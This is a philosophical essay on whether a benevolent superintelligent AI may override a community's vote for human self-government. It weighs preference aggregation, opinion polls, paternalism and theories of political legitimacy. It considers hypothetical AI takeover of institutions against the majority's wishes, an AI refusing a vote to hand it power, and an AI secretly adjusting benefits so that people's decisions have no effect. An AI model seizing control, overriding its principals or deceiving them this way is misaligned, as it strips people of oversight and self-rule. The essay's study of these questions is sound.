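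The comparison with physics is too reassuring, because the laws of physics do not change when people choose badly. If the AI would step in whenever the assembly's decisions became bad enough, humans would govern only within limits set by the AI. Publishing those limits would at least let people plan around them. The AI could also give up its power to intervene, but then it could not rescue anyone.

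### Restraint that nobody chose

One reader of *Free to Optimize* wants "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up." If an AI holds back because it has calculated that wiser people would want it to, that calculation sets the terms for how humans govern themselves.

For now this makes little difference in the community, because the 550 have already voted for human rule and the calculation would give the same result. But suppose 700 adults vote next year for the AI to decide, and it refuses because it predicts that they would want to govern themselves if they were wiser. It would be defying their actual wishes, just as a takeover would defy Clara's. A defender could say that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken takeover, because the assembly would still exist and the AI could accept the job later. This is true of most decisions, but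 accepting later would not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

Designers could build restraint in directly instead of relying on the calculation. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* recommends keeping AI systems' goals narrow so that no single set of values comes to dominate the future. But the designers would then be choosing the restraint for the community. Schwitzgebel would have a superintelligence seek others' approval before acting on what it thinks best, because he worries that a single dissenter could otherwise bring about an outcome that 99% of people think is worse. If an AI asked people how much help they wanted and kept to their answer, the community would have chosen the restraint itself.

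### Critics who reject any benevolent AI

Some critics think even a restrained superintelligence takes too much agency from people. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argues that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, because a good future depends on enhancing people's autonomy. People might be happy under such an agent, but *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) notes that American slave owners defended slavery by saying some slaves were happy.

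Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, argues that asking how to make an AI benevolent already gives it moral agency that belongs to humans. She thinks people fear that humans are too stupid, evil or insane to decide for themselves, so they hope an AI will find the right values and act on them. She also thinks the project cannot succeed, because what people call their values come from experience and culture, and these values change in new environments.

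Perry wants AI to widen the range of choices people can see. In her example, Jimmy comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. A chatbot asks him when he has felt like this before and helps him notice what those times had in common. He gradually sees that "I'm not worth people's time" is a habit of thought, not a fact. The chatbot doesn't need a theory of human values, although Perry admits that its trainers would influence it significantly.

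A defender of idealized values can reply that the extrapolation might lead to Perry's view. If informed people would agree with her, the AI should turn itself into something like Jimmy's chatbot, or shut down. Perry could answer that an AI in a position to make this decision already has too much power.

Yudkowsky's better reply is that somebody else may build a lethal AI first, and a chatbot like Jimmy's could not stop it. But this justifies only a guardian with a narrow and perhaps temporary job, and he shares much of the critics' concern about an AI that does more. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the novelist Iain Banks's fictional society in which superintelligent Minds provide whatever people ask for. Yudkowsky thinks its people need to make their own destiny without the Minds taking part.

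### If pride explains the wish to steer

The argument for restraint works only if people would still want to steer the future after their values were idealized, and the investigators have traced that wish in the 550 largely to pride. One reader of *Free to Optimize* suggests that the wish evolved because most agents that tried to steer our ancestors were selfish, and anyone who didn't resist would have ended up as slave labor. If so, resisting a benevolent AI may be a defense against a danger that no longer exists.

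Yudkowsky says in *Amputation of Destiny* that we have nothing except our own preferences from which to construct the future. On that view, a bad origin matters only if it would lead people to give up the wish on reflection. What the AI should do depends on what they would want:

- If they would learn where the wish came from and keep it, the AI should limit its help. Serving Clara's idealized values would then mean leaving her to govern, as she asks.
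- If they would keep it only for some purposes, the AI should limit its help only there. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. An AI could therefore cure cancer and leave the school budget alone.
- If they would give it up completely, this argument for restraint fails. The AI would still have to show that they would want it to take over now, against their actual refusal.
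- If there is no definite answer, Yudkowsky's rule is to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

People who no longer valued steering their own lives for its own sake might still have a reason to do it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky calls it a known principle of psychology that people are happier when they steer their own lives. This could justify an AI in holding back some help even from people without pride, but it would not require the AI to let their choices matter. The AI could secretly top the community up to 100 units every year, so that people enjoyed governing but their decisions had no effect on the total. Someone who wanted to govern only because it made her happy would have no reason to object.

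## Combining people who disagree about who should decide

Even an AI that knew exactly what Clara wanted would have to consider what her neighbours want. Omar, one of the 350, wants the AI to run the community's institutions at least as strongly as Clara wants humans to run them, and they can't both have what they want. People outside the example disagree too, although in most surveys far more people take Clara's side.

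### What people tell pollsters

About 8 in 10 US adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But someone who fears killer robots would give the same answer as someone who wants to govern herself, and one respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator*.

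Survey questions about government come closer to measuring the wish to author the future. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 60% said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. 27% accepted some role, though only 4% wanted a big one. Most respondents were happy for AI to help forecast the weather, so they weren't just hostile to the technology.

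Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five UK respondents chose the lowest of five answers, "do not support at all". The average was 1.40 out of 5 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Support was higher for AI that helped politicians decide, averaging 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. The word "robots" may have made the first idea sound sillier.

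Young American voters are the exception. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would let an advanced AI control most public policy, with 49% opposed. The Christian Post gives the sample size as 1,496. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, sponsored the poll. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the question began "If AI continues to improve" and proposed to "take power away from most human lawmakers". Anyone who despises lawmakers could say yes to that without thinking much about AI. An IE University survey, described in Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), found that most Europeans would replace some members of parliament with algorithms, but 69% of people in the UK were against it.

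Unlike these questions, one that the Collective Intelligence Project put to 1,103 people in 69 countries had them suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, about half wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them.

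The same survey write-up says that 36.6% of people think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. If so, many people who rate AI above politicians still don't want it to decide, which is about the closest thing to polling evidence of the authorship wish. But these people may think they would decide better than either. The share also seems to depend on how and when people are asked, since Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports 58% for local representatives. And the participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

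People may also reject the premise that the AI is better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proven more accurate, and its analyst took this as a sign of distrust. Someone who doesn't believe the AI is superior is answering a different question from the one about Clara.

Opinion on letting AI make decisions varies with country, age, education and politics. Pickering and colleagues found that younger people were more willing to allow it and people with degrees less willing. Right-leaning people were more supportive in the UK, while ideology made no significant difference in Japan. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,994 people in 35 countries and found that willingness to give AI roles such as doctor or teacher differed by nearly 30 percentage points between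 countries, even after adjusting for people's attitudes. Those aren't political roles, but countries probably disagree about giving AI political roles too.

The biggest gap in the surveys is that they don't measure how much people would give up for human control. Clara would give up 20 of the community's 100 units, and nobody knows how many of the 60% in Pew's survey would do the same. The surveys also don't compare how much each side cares, or cover an arrangement that might be permanent. They also leave open which humans should be in control. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' top choices to determine the development of superhuman AI were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. If a panel of scientists decided for her, Clara might feel she had little part in authoring the future.

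### Why one group's choice binds the rest

The community of 1,000 has one hospital and one budget. Whoever runs them runs them for everybody, so members who disagree about who that should be can't each get their own choice.

The problem is worse for civilization as a whole, because some people's choice settles the matter for others. Suppose one country hands its government to an AI, which makes the country so rich and powerful that its neighbours have to follow its lead. Their citizens then lose much of their authorship without having voted to give it up. If the neighbours prevent this by enforcing a worldwide ban on AI government, people like Omar lose the government they wanted.

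So the AI needs some way to combine their wishes. Someone has to choose a rule for counting them before there is a result, and whether the winners may impose that result on the losers is a further question.

### Counting, weighting and filtering

The simplest rule is one adult, one vote, under which humans win by 550 to 350. But this rule lets a majority that barely cares outvote a minority that cares a great deal. Suppose the 350 care twice as much, perhaps because many of them are ill and need the better clinics. If votes count in proportion to how much people care, the AI wins by 700 to 550.

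The designers might also remove votes that come from pride. Suppose the investigators can trace 60% of the 550 votes for human rule to pride alone. Removing them leaves 220, and the AI wins again with 350. But if the investigators examine the AI's 350 votes by the same standard and find that half come from motives just as bad, such as a fascination with gadgets or a wish to see the assembly humiliated, humans win by 220 to 175.

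| Rule | For human rule | For AI rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult, one vote | 550 | 350 | Humans |
| Weight by how much people care | 550 | 700 | AI |
| Filter the first group only | 220 | 350 | AI |
| Filter both groups | 220 | 175 | Humans |
| Filter both groups, then weight | 220 | 350 | AI |

The winner changes three times down the table, though nobody in the community has changed their mind. Small errors can also change the result. The AI wins the weighted vote once the 350 care roughly 1.6 times as much as the 550. After the investigators strike 330 votes for human rule, human rule wins only if they also strike at least 131 votes for the AI.

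Whoever decides which group to investigate can therefore decide who governs. It is easy to investigate only the 550, because "pride" is an obvious explanation for not wanting to come second to a machine, while the 350 seem merely sensible. Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm for AI has questionable origins too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Of those who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, but daily users averaged 49% on a test of 12 true-or-false statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents. If overconfidence disqualifies people who overrate humans, it should also disqualify people who overrate their understanding of AI.

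The Rutgers researchers also found that Democrats and Republicans had swapped places on confidence in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, and overall confidence had barely changed. AI improved enormously over that period, but it presumably didn't get better for Republicans and worse for Democrats. Party loyalty is a more likely explanation, and it would discredit opinions on both sides.

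A fair procedure would at least fix the test before anyone knew how many votes it would remove. The investigators could also read people's reasons with the words "human" and "AI" blacked out. This would help hide which side a person was on when the motive was something like spite, which looks much the same on either side. It would help less with pride in humanity, which readers would probably still recognize. The designers would do better to define the test broadly, for example by excluding any motive that has no bearing on how well the community would live. Clara could reply that governing herself is part of living well, and the designers would then need a view on whether it is.

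Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of what people prefer does not show which preferences to throw out, so any attempt to clean up preferences needs a standard from somewhere else. They add that such a list makes serious disagreements look like differences in taste. If the AI records only that Clara ranks human rule first and Omar ranks it second, it loses the reasons they could argue about. Omar might accept human rule if the assembly promised to fund the clinics, but the AI would not learn this by adding up votes.

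The AI is also a bad choice to apply the filter, because it would decide which votes to discard in an election where it is a candidate.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Weighting people may sound like an optional extra, but a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 suggests that it is hard to avoid. It starts from three assumptions:

- Each person has consistent preferences between gambles, so that a number, or utility, can represent how much they prefer each outcome, and they choose the gamble with the highest average utility.
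- The AI's ranking of options on everyone's behalf is consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the AI.

It follows that the AI must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight the AI gives it, and so on. Adding a constant to the total would make no difference. If the AI also favors any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, it can't give anyone a weight of zero.

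The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Doubling all of Omar's utilities would leave his choices between gambles unchanged, so those choices can't show that he cares twice as much as Clara. Showing that would require comparing two people's minds, and the designers have to decide how to do it. The theorem is consistent with both 550 to 350 and 550 to 700.

Filtering someone out gives them a weight of zero, so the AI would have no reason to give them what they want even if nobody else would be worse off. Reducing their weight instead is less harsh.

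The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second assumption in 1967, and his objection applies to the community. Suppose the 900 adults with a view agree to draw lots, with 550 chances in 900 of human rule and 350 of AI rule. With equal weights, and one point for each person who gets their way, human rule scores 550, AI rule scores 350 and the draw scores about 472 on average. Harsanyi's AI would therefore choose human rule over the draw. But many people would consider the draw fairer because it gives Omar a chance, and if they are right, an AI's consistency can lead it to treat people unfairly.

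Disagreement about facts can also make agreement misleading. Suppose the assembly and the AI each run half of the clinics for a year, and the winner governs for good. Clara supports the contest because she is sure that humans will win, and Omar because he is sure that the AI will. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It exists only because at least one side is wrong about who will win. An AI that already knows it would win should hesitate to treat Clara's support as consent.

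### Finding out how much people care

If strong preferences count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If the 350 claim to care twice as much, the 550 can respond by claiming to care three times as much.

One remedy is quadratic voting, a system that the economist Glen Weyl developed, in which people receive a budget of credits to spend across many issues. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, someone who cares twice as much about an issue has a reason to buy roughly twice as many votes on it. If Omar's side spent honestly, it would win by about 700 to 550.

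But this works only if people can also spend their credits on other issues. If everyone has 100 credits and this is the only issue, they will all buy 10 votes, and humans will win by 5,500 to 3,500, which is the original majority multiplied by ten. Holding other votes in later years wouldn't help much. If the AI takes over, there may be no later votes, so Clara has little reason to save her credits.

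The AI could instead estimate how much people care from their behaviour. Earlier experiments with learning from choices suggest that this requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. Here, a modest change in the estimate would change who governs. Asking the 550 to compensate the 350 for their lost benefits would be more informative. People who will pay for human rule probably want it, though this too favors people with more to spend.

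### Yudkowsky's coherence rule

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", which is different from majority agreement. Coherence increases as more people actively want an outcome, and as they want it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people oppose that outcome, but muddled opposition counts for less. In his example, 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might cancel out 60% with a weak, muddled one.

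He gave no formula, but the example implies that a strong, clear wish can count at least six times as much as a weak, muddled one. At that rate, if the others' wishes were weak and muddled, 92 adults with strong, clear wishes could outweigh all 550 of them, and 59 could outweigh 350.

This might seem to favor the AI, since investigators have found so much pride among the 550. But pride isn't muddle. Martin is muddled, because he wants human rule and is ashamed of the reason. Clara knows why she wants it and approves. Suppose that half of the 550 are like Martin, half are like Clara, and all 350 on the other side are perfectly clear. Counting Martin's half at one-sixth, the AI's side leads by 350 to about 321. (The comparison assumes that these people would want the same things after extrapolation, which might not be true.)

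Yudkowsky's AI would not act on that lead, even though it would win an election. In his design, it is easier to block an action than to approve one, and with 275 people like Clara, there is a lot of clear opposition. So the AI would leave the institutions alone, and humans would go on governing.

The rule protects people from an AI that acts without enough agreement, but it doesn't protect human government as such. If the AI already ran the community, it would seem to need that agreement to continue, so a determined minority could make it stop. This is reassuring if the assembly is ready to take over again, but alarming if people no longer know how to run services such as hospitals.

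Yudkowsky soon doubted that these rules belonged in the AI's initial design. Without them, the AI would need another way to combine people's wishes, and he might have it choose one based on their extrapolated wishes. But people who disagree about who should govern may also disagree about how to count those wishes. Clara's side does best if each adult gets one vote, while Omar's does best if strong feelings count for more.

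### Vetoes

Blocking is easiest when everyone has a veto. If any adult can stop the community from handing decisions to the AI, Clara alone can defeat the other 999. If any adult can also veto human rule, nobody can govern.

A softer version would require a two-thirds majority to hand over power. Of the 900 adults with a view, 600 would have to vote for the AI, and only 350 support it. Omar could fairly complain that this counts his vote for less than Clara's. The best answer is that a mistaken handover may be harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. That supports a high bar for giving the AI power and a low bar for taking it back, but not a two-thirds requirement in both directions, which would make AI rule just as hard to end once it had begun.

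### Sen's paradox

Perhaps each group could decide how to run its own affairs, and the AI could respect the results, so that nobody has to outvote anybody. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even this arrangement can conflict with giving people what they all want.

Sen's example of two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* also applies to the community. Suppose Clara's friends live in the east of town and Omar's live in the west, and the AI has time to run only one district.

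- The east would most like the AI to run neither district. If it must run one, the east would rather be that one, because it would watch the AI closely and the west would trust it with anything.
- The west would most like the AI to run the east, which it thinks needs the help more. Its second choice is for the AI to run the west, and its last is for the AI to run neither.

If each district decides for itself, the east refuses the AI and the west accepts it, so the AI governs only the west. But both districts would rather it governed only the east. If the AI follows that shared preference, it governs the people who refused it. Every option is therefore worse than another under one of two principles that seemed harmless, letting each district decide for itself and following the preferences they share.

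The trouble comes from each district's wishes about the other. An AI could exclude those with Dworkin's filter, but much of the authorship wish is about how other people will live. The alternative is to deny that an AI should always do what everyone prefers. Sen concluded that this principle is not as harmless as it looks. An AI designed only to satisfy preferences as far as possible would probably take over the east, on the grounds that nobody preferred the west. Clara would think this defeated the point of letting her district decide.

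### Letting communities choose separately

Real districts may care less about each other than these do, and then separate choice has considerable advantages. Suppose the community divides into two towns, and benefits per person stay the same as before. The 550 govern themselves and get 44 units. The 350 and the 100 indifferent people live under the AI and get 45. The total is 89, compared with 80 if humans run everything and 100 if the AI does. Everyone who has a preference gets the government they want, and nobody has to decide whose motives are respectable.

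But the towns may not stay separate. People in the AI's town start out 25% better off. If their benefits also grow by 3% a year while those in Clara's town grow by 2%, they will be about twice as well off after 50 years. Clara's town might then depend on its neighbour for medicine and defence, and make only decisions that people in the AI's town don't object to. This would disappoint those of the 550 who wanted humanity to shape its future.

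Someone also has to keep each town from interfering with the other. If an AI does this, it may be limited to guarding the border, but Clara's town will still be governing itself with an AI's permission. If a human army does, it may not be able to stop a town that has an AI.

Dividing the world along national borders would leave many people living under an arrangement they disagree with. Pickering and colleagues found much more support for AI decisions in Japan than in the UK, but most answers in Japan were still negative. Among young American voters, the two sides are only 8 points apart. People could move to a place that shares their view, but members of the same family may disagree.

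### People who cannot vote yet

The wish to author the future mostly concerns people who have not yet been born. If humans govern the community for another 500 years, the 1,000 adults alive now will be a small minority of everyone affected.

The AI could also predict how future people would vote and count those votes. But children will probably come to like the system they grow up with, whether that is AI rule or assemblies they attend. The predicted votes would then favor whatever the present generation had chosen, and counting more of them would only make that choice look better supported. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes a fixed group of people, and who governs will affect who meets, who has children, and therefore who exists.

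The surveys also don't show which way opinion is heading. Younger people in the UK and Japan are more open to AI government, and they may keep that view as they replace older generations, or they may become more cautious with age. But younger people can also be wary of AI. Fortune reports that Americans under 30 are more concerned than those over 60 about AI developing too fast.

Present voters can still leave part of the decision to future voters. The community could let the AI govern for ten years, require a new vote before it continues, and keep enough people trained to take over. Future adults would then have a choice, though not quite the one Clara had. The assembly could likewise promise to vote on AI rule every ten years. Omar might find that promise easier to believe, because the assembly already votes on AI rule every year.

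## Whether an override would be paternalistic or illegitimate

A method for combining people's wishes might favor AI rule, but the AI would still need to know whether it may impose that result on the 550 people who voted against it. They could object that an override is paternalistic because the AI would be managing them for their own good. They could also object that the AI has no right to govern them, whatever its reasons.

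Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. Joel Feinberg divided it into two kinds, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough, as when someone grabs the arm of a woman about to season her soup with poison she thinks is salt. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from fully voluntary choices, as when a government bans methamphetamine for people who fully understand its effects. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but thought hard paternalism was never a good reason for a criminal law.

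### Whether pride makes a choice involuntary

In Feinberg's view, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is under duress, is wrong about a relevant fact, reasons badly, hasn't considered the matter carefully, or is too emotional to think clearly. How voluntary a choice needs to be depends on how much harm it risks and whether anyone can undo that harm.

Several of these defects could apply to the 550. Overconfidence is a cognitive error that leads people to get facts wrong. Pride can also prevent clear thinking, as when a man who has just lost an argument refuses directions from the winner. If the wish for human rule is like that, an AI that overrode it would be stopping people from doing something they haven't really chosen.

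The other answer is that pride can be one of the values a person chooses by. Feinberg considers a choice fully voluntary when it faithfully represents the person's stable values. Clara stands by her pride after hearing the facts, so her vote represents her values well. It may still be unreasonable, but Feinberg does not equate voluntary choices with reasonable ones. Arneson imagines a man who impulsively races his car on a foggy road and likes being the kind of person who does that. Even this choice seems the man's own, although Feinberg would call it less than voluntary.

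The second answer is more convincing in Clara's case, while the first is more convincing for someone who has never seen the AI's estimates. But even the first answer doesn't justify a takeover. Whoever grabbed the woman's arm should let go once she knows what is in the shaker. Similarly, the AI might be justified in delaying a vote until everyone had heard the figures, but not in ignoring the vote afterwards.

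Martin, who is ashamed of his pride, is a harder case because his vote reflects only some of his values. Still, he loses 0.02 units from another year of human rule, and he can vote differently next year. By Feinberg's standard, such a choice doesn't need to be very voluntary, but a vote to ban AI rule forever would need to be more voluntary.

A defender of the takeover could say that it protects only the confused members of the 550, and that Clara's loss is a side effect. Feinberg used this kind of argument to defend laws that make everyone wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Such laws protect people who would forget the danger, and incidentally restrict people who would knowingly risk it. But few people care much about the color of their jacket, while Clara cares a great deal about who governs her. Telling the confused people the facts would protect them with much less loss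 to her.

The AI also can't justify overriding Clara by predicting that she will eventually be glad. Arneson points out that, on Feinberg's view, young adults should be free to take up smoking even if they know that older smokers usually regret it, because the decision belongs to the person making it now.

Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right. He argues that no right is absolute and that an interference can be slight when the good at stake is enormous. But he counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, and he distinguishes a seat belt law from a theocracy that dictates nearly every important decision. Taking over all of a community's institutions is a far bigger interference than a seat belt law, and it would gain each of the 550 only 0.02 units a year. Arneson's argument would support an override much more strongly if the assembly were about to poison the water supply.

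### The judgement that people cannot run their own lives

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because of the judgement behind it. A paternalist acts on the belief that someone can't effectively advance her own interests, and Quong argues that treating an adult this way denies or diminishes her moral status as a free and equal citizen. On this account, an override could wrong Clara even if it made her life better. Tracing her wish to pride or bias wouldn't answer this objection, because the AI would be using that explanation to show that she can't be trusted with her own affairs.

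In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) discusses the common reply that a belief can't wrong anyone if the evidence justifies it. He adds that everyone makes mistakes about what is good for them, so pointing one out doesn't imply that a person can't run her life. Equal moral status also doesn't depend on equal ability. Turner thinks the real danger is to people's social status, since others may think less of someone the authorities treat as incompetent.

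Turner seems right that the investigators did nothing wrong by reaching a true conclusion about pride. But an override could do serious social harm. Everyone would know that the AI had set aside 550 votes because the voters were proud, and the 350 might stop taking those people seriously about anything else. Turner thinks governments have an advantage over friends here, because they act at a distance, through general rules that don't single anyone out. An AI that examined each person's motives before discounting her vote would lose that advantage.

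The reply also works only if the AI's judgement is justified. The AI can prove that Clara would be healthier under its rule. If she agrees and still votes for the assembly, she hasn't made a mistake about how to get what she wants. The AI would have to judge that she wants the wrong things, and its estimates of health and income aren't evidence that she does.

### Refusing help on other people's behalf

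Feinberg gave people the right to decide about their own lives only "where the interests of others are not directly involved." Clara's vote involves other people's interests. Of the 20 units the community loses each year, 11 would have gone to the 550, 7 to the 350 who want the AI, and 2 to the 100 who are indifferent. Omar could complain that he asked for help and Clara refused it for him.

An AI that took over only for the sake of the 350 would not be acting paternalistically, because it would be protecting other people. This is probably the best argument for an override, since it doesn't treat anyone as a child. But on this argument the AI can't count the 11 units that the 550 have turned down for themselves. The argument also supports helping Omar, which the AI might be able to do without governing Clara, for example by running a clinic for anyone who wants to use it.

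The 550 can answer that public decisions always deny somebody something, and that Omar had a vote too. Arneson observes that a nation's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on "dreams and delusions." Nobody thinks the United States could rightly send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government was acting on demonstrably false theories. If the community has a similar right, the AI's better figures don't entitle it to intervene.

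However, a nation's right to make its own mistakes is a right against outsiders, and it doesn't settle what the nation owes its own minorities. Many people also think outsiders may step in when a government treats a minority badly enough. Losing a fifth of one's public benefits may not be that bad, but losing a child because the assembly rejected a better clinic might be, so the strength of Omar's complaint depends on what his share of the units consists of. Children also never voted for human rule, so an AI that protected them wouldn't be overriding their choice.

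### Serving people's "own" preferences

As Arneson notes, acting on a person's own view of her good isn't paternalistic. Designers might therefore say that the AI is only doing what Clara would want if she reasoned properly. This argument assumes that correcting her biases would reveal a definite preference, as in preference purification.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) presents a dilemma for this defense. If Clara's corrected preferences are already in her mind, then she must be acting against her own better judgement whenever she chooses inconsistently. This is implausible, because people who prefer the certain $1 million in Allais's puzzle aren't weak-willed, even if they are making a mistake. But if her corrected preferences are merely what she would want in better circumstances, they may not be hers in the relevant sense, because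 a fully informed Clara could want things that don't suit her as she is now.

Designers can cite experiments on wording and defaults to argue that Clara's vote is unreliable, but the same experiments suggest that she may have no stable underlying preference for the AI to obey instead.

Thoma's solution is to start from a person's fundamental attitudes and correct only clear mistakes in how she gets from them to a choice. This works for an adult who cares only about outcomes and has misread the figures. Correcting his mistake serves an aim he already has, although telling him about it would usually be enough. But Clara's wish for human authorship is itself a fundamental attitude. An AI that overrode it would be replacing one of her aims, so her own view of her good could not justify the override.

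### Being right and being in charge

An override for Omar's sake would not be paternalistic, but the AI could still lack the right to govern. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) distinguishes authority, the moral power to create duties by giving orders, from legitimacy, the moral permission to give and enforce those orders. He argues that neither follows from knowing what should be done: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

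Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for ruling people be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who simply want power over others, don't qualify. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, Estlund says, that does not make it permissible to coerce atheists for reasons drawn from Catholic doctrine.

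A bad origin would not by itself disqualify Clara's objection. Even if pride is the reason she would rather belong to a community that runs itself, that preference is neither crazy nor vicious. A neighbour who opposed the AI because she enjoyed bossing the 350 around would be disqualified. So most of the 550 could still block the override.

Estlund usually imagines people who reasonably doubt that the supposed experts are experts. But in the community, the AI's estimates are right, and everyone might come to accept them. If they did, Clara would have to argue that expertise isn't enough even when nobody doubts it. Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) replies that "because I know best," if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." It adds that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability comes close to a circular defense of democracy.

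Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, accepts that expertise can justify political authority, but thinks political questions are often too complex for anyone to have reliable enough expertise. The AI has that expertise about clinics, but it is doubtful that anyone has it about how much self-government is worth. *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's failings, so it isn't justified if much the same failings would keep them from following the expert. If the proud 550 second-guessed every order, the community might gain little of the 20 units.

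The most interesting argument for the AI comes from Estlund's own theory. He thinks that if you would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, your refusal is void and you have the same duty to obey as if you had agreed. Suppose a friend who has helped you a lot lately asks you to clean his garage under his direction, and you wrongly say no. On Estlund's view, you still have a duty to do as he directs. An AI could argue that the 550 owe their sick neighbours better clinics and were wrong to refuse. Their refusal would then be void because of what it did to other people, whether or not it came from pride.

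But it would give the AI authority only in Estlund's narrow sense, which doesn't include a right to enforce. Your friend may not force you to clean the garage, and if you wrongly refuse to lend him your car, he still may not take it. Similarly, the 550 might have a duty to hand over the institutions even if the AI has no right to seize them.

### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and his answer is friendlier to experts. As Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains, Raz thinks an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. It must meet these conditions:

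- People act more as they have reason to act if they follow the authority than if they don't.
- The matter is one on which it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself.
- The authority bases its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

By assumption, the AI meets the first condition on matters such as health and safety. Raz gives consent only a minor role, so a refusal doesn't automatically defeat the AI's claim. The second condition is the main obstacle. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their projects, commitments and relationships, and this can give them a reason to decide for themselves even if they will decide worse. For example, an AI shouldn't assign people husbands, even if it could pick the perfect one for each person.

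For Raz, whether self-government, like marriage, is something people should do for themselves doesn't depend on what they believe. Showing that the wish for human rule rests on pride or bias therefore makes little difference. If people should govern themselves, the AI lacks authority even if everyone who says so is proud, and if they needn't, nobler motives wouldn't change that. The wish might still matter indirectly, because some of the 550 have made governing a personal project, and people have reasons to pursue their projects however they came to adopt them.

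A defender of the AI could reply that most of government isn't like marriage, since getting drug safety right is surely more important than deciding it oneself. This is a good reply, but it supports giving the AI particular jobs, not the final say over everything. Whether the town should build a theatre or a swimming pool seems much more like a question for its people. The third condition also restricts the AI, because an AI that aimed only at 100 units of benefit would be ignoring any reason people have to govern themselves.

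Kirby asks whether an authority must also convince people that it meets these conditions before it has authority over them. If so, the AI has no authority over Clara until she is convinced; if not, it could have authority over people who reject it. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose between these answers but needs both. Raz needs the first to claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgement, and the second to defend governments that promote a good life among citizens with false ideas of what one is.

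### The kind master

Raz would accept a ruler that served people well enough, at least on some matters. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends a republican tradition that would reject such a ruler. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do whatever he likes all day, but only because the master lets him.

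An override would therefore be domination even if the AI were perfectly benevolent. Clara's pride wouldn't justify it, because her complaint doesn't depend on her motives. It doesn't even depend on her wanting to govern, since a master dominates even a slave who is content.

Pettit's view also counts against relying on an AI's restraint. If an AI could take over whenever it liked but held back out of respect, the community would still depend on its goodwill. Pettit distinguishes this from the possibility that a dominating agent might appear. The community isn't dominated just because a company might build a powerful AI, but it is once the AI exists and knows that it could take control. On this view, denying an AI that power is safer than teaching the AI not to use it.

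The best republican defense of AI rule is that Pettit doesn't object to government as such. He thinks laws need not dominate people who share equally in controlling the state through elections, courts and protest. They should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as "tough luck" rather than the result of officials' ill will. AI rule might meet this standard if the community elected the AI and could remove it. An override can't, because the AI would be taking power after losing the vote. Omar could add that he loses that vote every year, and might reasonably wonder whether his losses are still just bad luck.

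Pettit's paper is largely a reply to Niko Kolodny, who thinks people's complaint is really about being someone's inferior. Kolodny holds that only individual, natural persons can be superior in this sense, so Clara might have no such complaint against an AI. She could still have one against the people who control it, such as the executives of the company that trained it.

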